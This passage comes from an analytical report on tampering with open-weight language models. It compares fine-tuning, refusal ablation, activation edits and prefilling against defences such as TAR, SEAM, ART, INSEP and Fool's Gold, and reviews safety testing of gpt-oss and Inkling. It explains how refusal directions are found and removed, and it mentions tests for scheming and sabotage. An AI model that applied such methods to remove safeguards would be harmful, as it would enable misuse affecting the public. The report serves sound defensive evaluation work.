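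For open-weight models, an unexpected activation attack would be more relevant than an unexpected prompt attack. Che and colleagues held out only prompt attacks, so a developer cannot tell from their result of 64 out of 65 whether fine-tuning would also match activation attacks that nobody has tried. Fine-tuning did better than the two activation attacks they used, which is some evidence that it would, though from a small sample.

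Che and colleagues also attacked nine other versions of the same Llama model. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and one was uncensored. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on all eight refusing models, but not on the uncensored one, which had few refusals to remove. With only nine models, they found no reliable correlation between the results of tampering and those of the prompt attacks. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but this is less informative than the earlier 89% because eight components are always enough to explain all the variation among nine models.

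However, tampering did not generally outperform a private attack from the company Haize Labs that spreads a request over several turns of conversation, although vulnerability to the two correlated well. The results of fine-tuning are therefore not always an upper limit on what prompts can do, at least when the tester fine-tunes only briefly.

### Harmful answers from a model that still works

Hossain and colleagues looked at refusals in more models and searched harder for effective attacks. They tested 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 with extra defences. For each model and each fine-tuning attack, they ran 40 trials with different training settings, as an attacker with some patience might.

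The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, in which a language model rates whether an answer complies with a harmful request, how specific it is and how convincing it sounds. A wrong answer can score well on all three. The trials that produced the highest scores sometimes damaged the model badly. Before tampering, Qwen3-8B answered 59% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a general exam with ten options per question. The full fine-tuning run with its highest harmfulness score left it at 18%, not far above guessing, so it would be of little use to anyone even though it would agree to almost any request.

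To exclude such cases, Hossain and colleagues discarded every trial in which a model lost more than 10% of its original exam score, so Qwen3-8B, for example, had to stay above about 53%. From the remaining trials, they took the one with the highest harmfulness score. All 21 models still scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. That figure is the score after tampering, not the increase. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, started at 0.64 and reached 0.90.

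Scores rose further when Hossain and colleagues allowed a loss of 20% instead of 10%, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models. They say an attack can succeed even when the loss exceeds the limit. An attacker who keeps the original model for ordinary work would not mind if the tampered copy became worse at history or law, as long as its harmful answers were correct.

General exam scores are an imperfect guide to a tampered model's other abilities. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions did too in 79% to 89% of cases. But scores on a test of practical biology research skills showed no correlation with MMLU-Pro scores. A developer worried about biological misuse would also need a limit based on biology scores.

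Evaluators who don't measure ability can also easily mistake a weak model for a safe one. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen base model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model scored lower because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

Eight of the nine attacks were forms of fine-tuning, including two that used only harmless training text. The most effective of these added a misleading justification to harmful requests during training and scored highest on 14 of the 21 models. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights.

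The only attack that operated at inference time was an embedding attack, which searches for extra prompt-like numbers to feed into the model. It raised harmfulness comparatively little on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. However, it might have done better with the 40-trial search over settings used for other attacks. Hossain and colleagues ran it with only one published group of settings because each run used seven to eight times the computing resources of a fine-tuning attack. The attack also enters the model at the first layer, so its results provide little evidence about edits at later layers. None of the nine attacks was refusal ablation, although one of the five defended models had been trained against a simulated version of it.

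These results show that fine-tuning can defeat refusals in all 21 small models without much loss of general ability. They don't show whether a developer who already knew this would learn anything from testing activation edits.

### The safety gap at different sizes

Dombrowski and colleagues come closest to comparing the two, because they used both fine-tuning and refusal ablation on most of their models. The table gives their biology results for the Llama 3 family, where the safety gap is the increase in the product of accuracy and compliance after tampering. They fine-tuned the models on 51 harmful examples. The gaps are calculated from the rounded published figures.

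| Parameters | Compliance as released | Compliance after fine-tuning | Compliance after refusal ablation | Gap after fine-tuning | Gap after refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2% | 58% | 67% | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion | 3% | 70% | 85% | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 8 billion | 0% | 73% | 98% | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 18% | 78% | 99% | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 405 billion | 3% | 80% | No result | 0.65 | No result |

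Removing the safeguards by ablation barely changed accuracy on the biology questions. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.73 before ablation and 0.74 after. Accuracy was higher in larger models, ranging from 0.57 for the smallest to 0.85 for the largest, so once the models complied, the larger ones had a higher product of accuracy and compliance.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between a model's scores before and after ablation widens as models grow. This holds for most of the range, but the gap shrinks between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters because the released 70-billion-parameter model already complied with 18% of the requests. The larger model still scores higher after ablation, at about 0.81 compared with 0.73. The score after ablation probably matters more than the gap for a release decision, since a model with poor safeguards can have a small gap and still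 be dangerous.

The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, complied with 74% of biology requests as released. Fine-tuning it on harmful examples lowered this to 51%, so the gap between its tampered and released versions is negative. Refusal ablation failed on this model because the method could not find a suitable direction to remove. Dombrowski and colleagues also could not produce a good ablated version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama on their hardware, so their results for the smallest and largest models come from fine-tuning alone.

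In the nine models where ablation worked, it produced more compliance on biology than any of the fine-tuning runs. It also did less damage to the quality of answers. On 100 harmless trivia questions, the quality rating of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's answers fell from 0.93 to 0.70 after fine-tuning on harmful examples but only to 0.92 after ablation. A developer who used that fine-tuned version to estimate misuse would have underestimated how often the ablated model complied and how well it could answer.

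Dombrowski and colleagues stored the ablation in the weights, so this is a weight-level result. But they found the direction by comparing activations, and they tested candidate directions by removing them during a run. A fixed removal has the same effect at run time as in the weights, so their figures should also apply to an attacker who makes the same edit in the activations. This is the best evidence in the three studies that a fine-tuning test can miss something an activation edit would reveal.

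Their fine-tuning was light, though. It ran for between 4 and 24 steps on the harmful examples, whereas Hossain and colleagues used 1,350 examples and allowed up to 1,024 steps. More thorough fine-tuning might have removed the difference. In two of the larger Qwen models, the two methods gave nearly the same compliance, with 99% after ablation and 98% after the best fine-tuning run in one, and 98% and 97% in the other. A careful fine-tuning test may therefore be enough to measure whether refusals can be removed, but a quick one can produce clearly lower compliance than ablation.

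### Newer and larger models

Che and colleagues used only versions of one 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. Hossain and colleagues added two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and found them about as easy to tamper with as the small ones, but they tried only fine-tuning. GLM-5.3 is much more capable than any model in the three studies.

In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied one standard form of refusal ablation to the weights of 24 models with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters. The effect depended more on a model's safety training and design than on its size. Some models, both small and large, lost refusals on every subject, while Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7 barely changed. The three work for a security company that wants models without refusals for authorised hacking tests. They used the same procedure on every model,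 so a model that barely changed might still lose its refusals if an attacker adjusted the edit. They also counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so they could miss unhelpful answers that didn't contain those phrases.

Newer models are not reliably harder to modify. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs, including Gemma 2 with Gemma 4 and a Qwen2.5 model with Qwen3.8. After attacks that remove refusal directions from the weights, the newer model's refusal rate on 972 harmful prompts ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than the older model's. With a newer method that adjusts the weights without looking for a direction, the range was 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Young ran that method only once per model for the main comparison, and some of the results changed with how much damage the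 attack was allowed to do. Still, the spread is wide enough that a developer could not safely assume results from last year's model apply to this year's.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that when models reason in writing before they answer, the reasoning disrupts simple attempts to steer refusal through activations. Dombrowski and colleagues found high compliance after ablation in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which answer without this step, so their results may overstate the effect of the same edit on a reasoning model. An attacker could respond with a more complicated edit or by also interfering with the reasoning.

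*Steering Externalities* (2026) tested run-time edits directly, using activation steering meant for harmless purposes, such as making a model more cooperative or getting it to answer in a structured data format. Refusals of harmful requests fell in every model tested, though by less for the data format. Fine-tuning on harmless text has a similar effect. The results also mean that a company that steers a model to make it more useful could weaken its safeguards without changing the weights.

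The scores also measure dangerous ability only indirectly. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that their product would overestimate the danger if models were worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones on the same subject. None of the three studies tested whether anyone could use the answers to carry out a harmful task.

The three studies also left out the activation edits that fine-tuning is least likely to imitate. None tried an edit that switches on only under certain conditions. None combined activation edits with other attacks, although *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* found that combining refusal ablation with prefilling beat either one alone in a few settings. Researchers would need to give activation edits and fine-tuning the same search effort on the same recent models to find out whether activation edits reveal more.

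## Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

Ordinary refusal training fails under nearly every kind of tampering, so testing ordinary models can't show whether a test of one attack can replace a test of another. Some researchers have built safeguards specifically to withstand fine-tuning. If those safeguards also withstood refusal ablation and prefilling, a developer could run a fine-tuning test and skip these less demanding attacks. Tests from 2026 suggest that the safeguards often fail against them, at least when the safeguard works by making the model refuse.

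### How the defences work

TAR, a method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), is designed to make harmful fine-tuning less effective. During safety training, the developer simulates several steps of an attack, measures how harmful the model has become, and adjusts the starting weights so that the same steps would achieve less.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, try to make harmful retraining destructive instead. Let *g*ₕ be the change to the weights that would most improve the model's harmful answers, and *g*ₒ the change that would most improve its ordinary ones. Their method, SEAM, trains the model to lower

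cos(*g*ₕ, *g*ₒ) = (*g*ₕ · *g*ₒ) / (|*g*ₕ| |*g*ₒ|)

This is 1 when the two changes point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. When it is close to −1, each step the attacker takes towards harmful answers also reduces the model's general ability.

RepNoise trains the model to produce activations close to random noise when it processes harmful questions. This should leave little information about harmful content in those activations for an attacker to recover through fine-tuning.

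TAR, SEAM and RepNoise start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material, whereas data filtering removes that material from the training data.

### Claims that did not last

The paper that introduced RepNoise reported that a model with this defence still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with the same model, code and settings, but shuffled the training examples and ran the attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the model from the most successful run scored about as high for harmfulness as the original Llama 2 model without the defence.

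TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks, most of which were the same kind of fine-tuning with different settings, and claimed it could resist up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. Qi and colleagues could break this defence too by changing only the random seed. Their results also changed when they used different training software, slightly different settings or a different prompt format.

They recommend that developers claim only what they have tested, and they compare such claims to the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

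Similar problems appear in later work. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) write in *One Step to the Side* that researchers still mostly test these defences against fixed attacks, which are not adapted to how the defence works. Fine-tuning also overcame the safeguards in all five defended Llama models that Hossain and colleagues tested.

RepNoise and TAR were presented as defences against fine-tuning only, and Qi and colleagues tested them only against fine-tuning. Their results show that the defences were weaker than claimed against that attack, but leave open how they perform against an attacker who does no training.

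### Attacks that skip the training

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav added SEAM or TAR to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, then attacked them with prefilling and refusal ablation. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for three public prompt sets.

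| Prompts | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
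| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

Kuo and colleagues summarise their results as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The rise comes mainly from refusal ablation. The 16% is for a 1-billion-parameter model with TAR. Prefilling alone, with one fixed opening, had little effect on the larger models. It had more effect on some smaller models when combined with ablation. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM, ablation alone succeeded 41% of the time, and the two attacks together succeeded 80% of the time.

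TAR's result on HarmBench doesn't fit the summary, because 29% of requests succeeded before any attack. The paper also gives two figures for ablation in that case, 33% and 77%, so it is hard to say how well TAR did.

The ablation success rates are for an attacker who makes many attempts. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as successful if any version produced a harmful answer. With only ten versions, chosen for how well they worked on other prompts, the success rate was still between 70% and 96% against SEAM, but between 15% and 61% against TAR. Trying ten versions takes little effort, but the attacker also has to recognise which answer is any good.

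TAR's better resistance came with a large drop in general ability. The defended model answered 47% of questions correctly on the general exam MMLU, compared with 68% for the original model and 63% with SEAM. TAR's resistance may therefore partly reflect damage to the model.

In a separate experiment, Kuo and colleagues attacked defended versions of the same Llama model with both fine-tuning and ablation. One of the defences was their own method, ART, which trains a model to withstand ablation.

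| Defence | Success of fine-tuning (%) | Success of refusal ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 99 |
| SEAM | 73 | 98 |
| TAR | 50 | 83 |
| ART | 77 | 65 |
| TAR and ART together | 43 | 67 |

A developer who tested the TAR model only with fine-tuning would have seen harmful requests succeed half the time and missed that ablation succeeded 83% of the time. ART had the opposite effect, weakening ablation but not fine-tuning. Resistance to one attack was a poor guide to resistance to the other. The exact numbers call for some caution, because ablation succeeded against TAR on only 26% of BeaverTails prompts in the first experiment and on 83% in this one, which had a different set-up.

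*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, supports the same conclusion. It tested three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a 1-billion-parameter Llama with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into its original training. The two attacks were refusal ablation and a combination of malicious instructions and prefilling. The study reports substantial increases in harmful responses and concludes that safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning remain brittle under these attacks, which require fewer resources.

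Kuo and colleagues stored their edits in the weights, but these were fixed removals, which work equally well on activations. Adding refusal ablation to a fine-tuning test therefore matters a good deal to a developer, but it makes very little difference whether testers apply it to the weights or to the activations. Neither study tried a conditional edit that exists only at run time.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

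Removing a model's refusals can't reveal something it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well such ignorance lasts. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter used a keyword list and removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. They found no loss of unrelated abilities.

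The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid representation rerouting, recovered no hazardous knowledge from them. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is still not very much. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and someone who can run it could probably run a longer one. The researchers think good training data may be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and benchmarks cost more than $200,000 to make.

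But an attacker may be able to get data more easily. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes a study in which fine-tuning open-weight models on harmless answers from safeguarded frontier models closed up to 71% of gaps in harmful capability.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried an activation attack modelled on those of Che and colleagues. It worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. They suspect the attack made the model better at taking multiple-choice tests, which doesn't require any biology. On the original WMDP biology questions, always picking the longest option gives 46% accuracy, well above guessing. They had removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some shortcuts may remain. Multiple-choice scores could therefore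 make it look as if an activation attack had recovered knowledge the model never had.

They did not test refusal ablation. Their models had no instruction training, so there would have been few refusals to remove. A developer would normally add refusal training to a filtered model before release. Ablation could probably remove those refusals, but it couldn't supply the biology knowledge that filtering had kept out of the model.

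Documents in the prompt can supply knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a research abstract containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. Adding representation rerouting made them worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and documents together. The researchers note that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model. A capable model might still help by explaining a difficult paper or combining several. Questions about a single abstract don't measure that kind of help.

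Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering gives more lasting protection when it covers a whole scientific or engineering field. It works less well for narrow scientific topics and for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. How well it works for hacking is still unclear, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Evidence is mixed on whether other changes to the training data can protect refusals. In safety pretraining, developers filter harmful text, rewrite some of it as educational or cautionary material, label what is harmful and add examples of refusals. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained with different parts of this recipe, and four other open models. They tried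 to remove refusals with an edit at run time that left the stored weights unchanged. The version trained on filtered and rewritten text refused the most harmful prompts at first but lost many of those refusals after the edit. The version trained with the full recipe kept nearly all of its refusals.

This is hard to reconcile with *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which found SafeLM brittle even though it is the same size and also went through safety pretraining. A difference in attack strength could explain the conflicting results. Agnihotri and colleagues applied one standard edit to every model, with only 50 harmful prompts, and counted refusals without checking whether the answers were useful. That edit did not reduce a Qwen3 model's refusals, but Russinovich removed refusals from Qwen3-14B after a more thorough search.

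### Hiding the refusal signal

Defenders have responded by training models to resist refusal ablation. ART simulates the attack during training and changes the weights so that the ablated model is worse at producing harmful answers. On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, it reduced ablation's success rate from 93% to 49%. It also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a defence that plants a false refusal signal, stronger than the real one, so that an attacker removes the false signal and leaves the real refusals in place. One run takes about two minutes on a single high-end processor. According to Russinovich, an attacker who adapts to the defence and estimates the signal again can bring the attack's success rate back to 65%.

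Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to leave the attacker without a clear signal. An attacker finds the refusal direction by comparing activations from harmful and harmless requests. INSEP trains the model so that the two groups overlap along that direction, using a measure of how far apart they are:

*d* = (*m*ₕ − *m*ₒ)² / (*v*ₕ + *v*ₒ)

Here *m*ₕ and *m*ₒ are the average positions of harmful and harmless requests along the direction, and *v*ₕ and *v*ₒ are their variances, which measure each group's spread. Suppose the averages are 10 and 2 and both variances are 2. Then *d* is 64 / 4 = 16, and the groups are easy to tell apart. If training moves the averages to 6 and 5, *d* falls to 0.25, and comparing the groups gives the attacker very little useful information. The training also rewards the model for keeping its original refusals and its ordinary answers, so the model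 has to refuse in a way that still works after this direction is removed.

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models of between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, using four attacks related to ablation, plus prefilling. On Qwen2.5-7B, standard ablation gave a harmfulness score of 0.80 without a defence, 0.16 with ART and 0.05 with INSEP. When a program searched automatically for an effective edit, the scores were 0.85, 0.60 and 0.17, respectively. The INSEP model did as well on MMLU as the original and refused only slightly more harmless requests.

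Outside researchers have therefore tested ART, although they have a rival defence. ART helped a lot against standard ablation and much less against the automated search. It also made this model more vulnerable to prefilling, with a score of 0.30 compared with 0.10 for the undefended version. Brugere and colleagues tested ART alone, although Kuo and colleagues designed it to supplement other defences.

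AMRA, another defence against ablation, had the lowest average harmfulness on Qwen2.5-7B, but only 53% of its replies answered the question, compared with 99% for the undefended model. Brugere and colleagues use a combined score that multiplies safety by the quality of replies and by the share of MMLU accuracy the model has kept. AMRA scored 0.42, the undefended model 0.47, and INSEP 0.86.

INSEP's results come from its inventors, who also chose the attacks. They did not test fine-tuning or an attacker who uses optimisation to find a new direction in the defended model. Their attacks mostly used prompts that overlapped with INSEP's training data, though they report that the defence held against a separate set of prompts. The history of TAR and RepNoise is a good reason to wait for outsiders to try to break INSEP before relying on it.

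### Wrong answers after tampering

Russinovich's defence, Fool's Gold, assumes that the attacker will remove refusals. It simulates ablation during training and teaches the model to give convincing answers that contain a critical mistake, but only when the ablation is applied. Without an attack, the model should refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones as before.

Seven of the eight models Russinovich tested met the targets set in advance. After ablation, 51% to 90% of their answers to hazardous chemical and biological requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, as judged by a language model. Those rates were 27 to 84 percentage points higher than for the same models without the defence. On Qwen3-14B, the rate was 90% with the defence and 19% without it.

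To measure how much an attacker could recover by asking repeatedly, Russinovich took 64 answers to each request and combined the most common value for every critical detail. Across 24 requests per model, this produced a fully usable procedure for 8% on Qwen3-14B, 25% on gemma-4-31B and 63% on Qwen3.5-27B. The defence on Qwen3.5-27B makes a single answer unreliable but does little to stop an attacker who asks many times.

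Outside information weakens the defence too. Russinovich fine-tuned the tampered Qwen3-14B on 100 unchecked answers from a different model without refusals. The share of answers with a fatal flaw fell from 83% to 30%, and the share of critical details the model got right rose from 16% to 38%. An undefended version got 53% of these details right without this training and the same 38% with it, so most of the correct details probably came from the new data.

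Fool's Gold does nothing against someone who gets past refusals with a prompt, because the model has not entered the altered state. It also fails if the developer publishes an undefended copy, which limits it to new models. The defense also has drawbacks for people who mean no harm. Even without tampering, the defended gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong answers to ordinary laboratory questions about 5 percentage points more often than the original. Someone who downloads a modified copy for legitimate research could receive false instructions with no sign that they are false. In an audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs contained mistakes that could make a procedure more dangerous, compared with 1.3% of flawed outputs from undefended models.

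Russinovich designed both the defence and the attacks on it, and lists adaptive fine-tuning among the attacks not yet tested. Outside testers would need a different kind of test from those used for refusals, because a classifier that checks only whether the model complied would count nearly every attack on a Fool's Gold model as a success. They would have to check whether the answers were correct, which for hazardous procedures takes specialist knowledge and is much slower than counting refusals.

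## What developers and outside testers assume

Few developers publish a full threat model, but their tests imply one. A company that counts how often its finished model refuses harmful requests assumes an attacker who can only send prompts. If it first trains the refusals away, it assumes an attacker who has the weights and knows how to change them.

### What developers report

Casper and colleagues checked which kinds of safety work the developers of popular open-weight models had written about. In October 2025 they took the ten most downloaded organisations on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose model that year, and picked each one's most downloaded 2025 release. The list included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss had a published tampering test. Six of the ten developers mentioned selecting training data for safety,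 some in no more than three sentences, and none mentioned training a model to resist tampering.

The survey covers only what companies reported, and Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may use a technique without writing about it. They also did not judge the quality of the work developers described. But OpenAI's published tampering test used fine-tuning, so none of the ten models came with a reported test of activation edits.

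The survey's one-in-ten figure is for 2025 and predates Gemma 4, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 and Nemotron 3. The developers of those models may report more than they did for earlier ones. At least one 2026 release, Inkling from the American company Thinking Machines, came with a published account of a fine-tuning test.

### OpenAI's well-funded attacker

Developers of earlier open-weight models often estimated possible harm by measuring how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that a determined attacker would change the model first. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the team made the most dangerous version of it they could, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

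Their imagined attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialist training data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The attacker also has good tools for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The attacker can train gpt-oss much further but cannot build a model of similar quality from scratch.

That last limit probably reflects expertise more than money. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million Nvidia H100 hours. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. Either way, the attacker is far better funded than someone who only wants to remove refusals, which can cost just a few dollars.

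Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on general tests such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) stayed about the same. They then trained this helpful-only model in two dangerous subjects.

For biology, they trained the model to research questions with a web browser and gave it specialist material. Some of this material was about finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill where the model was furthest behind human experts. They note that a novice probably lacks the expertise to assemble some of the data.

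Wallace and colleagues tested the retrained model on four sets of questions. The released model scored zero on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, because it refused to answer them. The retrained version scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%, but it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. Compared with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse, it scored one point higher on the set about unwritten laboratory know-how and lower on the other three. They ran four more biology tests with the nonprofit SecureBio. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek R1 model with web access.

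Training on hacking tasks made much less difference. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 security puzzles and tested it on harder ones meant for professionals. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed about 3 points below o3's. Neither model got through any of five small simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused in these tests, so training had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from problems such as managing its time badly, mishandling its tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. Other ways of improving the model's performance, including letting it choose between several possible next steps, added at most 4 points.

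OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach High for biology, chemistry or hacking either.

OpenAI also tested against a much weaker attacker, who can only prompt the released model with its refusals intact. It combined harmful requests with known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past refusals. About 98% to 99% of the model's answers stayed within OpenAI's policies. This test measured the model's robustness, while OpenAI used the retrained model to measure capability.

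### Activation edits and the gpt-oss result

Wallace and colleagues report no test of activation edits. This is a gap by the standard in OpenAI's own model card, which is to test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Refusal ablation is well known and takes little compute, so it seems to belong in that range.

Outside reviewers had a chance to raise activation edits. OpenAI showed a draft and unpublished details of its method to SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. The changes it describes include more training data on protocols, a new set of laboratory questions and better tools for the model. It also lists three urgent recommendations it did not adopt. None of these involves activation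 edits, though OpenAI does not describe all 22.

The gap probably made little difference to OpenAI's conclusion, because ablation removes refusals and the training had already removed nearly all of them. In the hacking tests, the model hadn't refused even before that training.

An activation edit might still have brought out biology knowledge that gpt-oss had but did not use. Wallace and colleagues did not test this directly, but one of their comparisons suggests gpt-oss had little such knowledge. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. To measure the effect, they removed refusals from o4-mini, a closed model whose training data had not been reduced in this way, and compared it with gpt-oss. The models had similar general ability and did about equally well in biology. If gpt-oss had much unused biology knowledge, it should have done worse than o4-mini.

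Some doubt remains. Dombrowski and colleagues found that ablated models complied more often and gave better answers than models fine-tuned on a few harmful examples. OpenAI's training was much more thorough and preserved the model's general ability, so the same difference is less likely for gpt-oss, but the study did not test an ablated version. Wallace and colleagues list limits that may matter more. Their training sets were fairly small, they gave the model only basic tools, and an attacker might benefit from training it on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

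The study also does not establish how hard the safeguards are to remove. OpenAI had judged the model acceptable even if it refused nothing, so it did not need to know. If a model would be dangerous without refusals, its developer would need to measure that difficulty, and giving an expert team millions of dollars' worth of computing would not measure it.

### Inkling and its helpful-only versions

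Thinking Machines' Inkling model accepts text, images and audio. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the model's release date as 15 July 2026 and lists fine-tuning as one purpose of publishing the weights. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company describes how it assessed Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small.

The company's own staff ran three groups of tests. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured what the models knew and whether they could use it in realistic settings. The second covered direct requests for harmful content, and harmful behaviour when the models were using tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

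Four outside organisations also had early access:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tried to bring out dangerous abilities in hacking and in weapons of mass destruction.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

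Thinking Machines doesn't say what access these organisations had or which attacks they used. It reports that they found no abilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models or, where relevant, no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models. The second finding is not very reassuring, because FAR.AI had easily got past the safeguards of another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two months before Inkling came out.

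The company did not rely on refusals when deciding to publish. It writes that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard in an open-weight model, and it fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. In its tests on weapons and hacking, these helpful-only versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

This attacker is weaker than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines calls the exercise a search for worst-case capabilities, but it describes training the models only to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss in biology and hacking. Thinking Machines' post does not include the budget, the amount of training, the remaining refusal rate or any scores. The refusal rate is particularly important because light fine-tuning can leave more refusals than ablation does. If Inkling's helpful-only versions still refused some requests, the company could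 have underestimated their capabilities, and testing an ablated copy would have been an easy way to check.

Thinking Machines knew about this attack. In the same post, it cites Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal ablation as an example of what researchers learned from open weights, but it does not describe trying ablation on Inkling. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, lists "refusal-suppressed variants" among the safety tests. That phrase could refer to ablation but more likely describes the fine-tuned versions.

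Outsiders have less information about Inkling than about gpt-oss. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison found Inkling's model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

Thinking Machines first offered its next model, which has 594 billion parameters, through its own fine-tuning service, Tinker, and kept the weights closed (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 5 November 2026). It planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. While the weights are closed, the company can see how customers use the model and can withdraw access.

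Customers of such a service can prompt and retrain a model but normally cannot edit its activations, so monitoring them does not warn the developer about attacks that edit activations. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* includes a stage that could provide this warning, in which vetted safety researchers get white-box access. Thinking Machines proposes this stage as a way to encourage new safety research and does not make it a condition of release.

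### A government test before the weights were public

Outside testers often have less access than the people who will later download the model. Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted.

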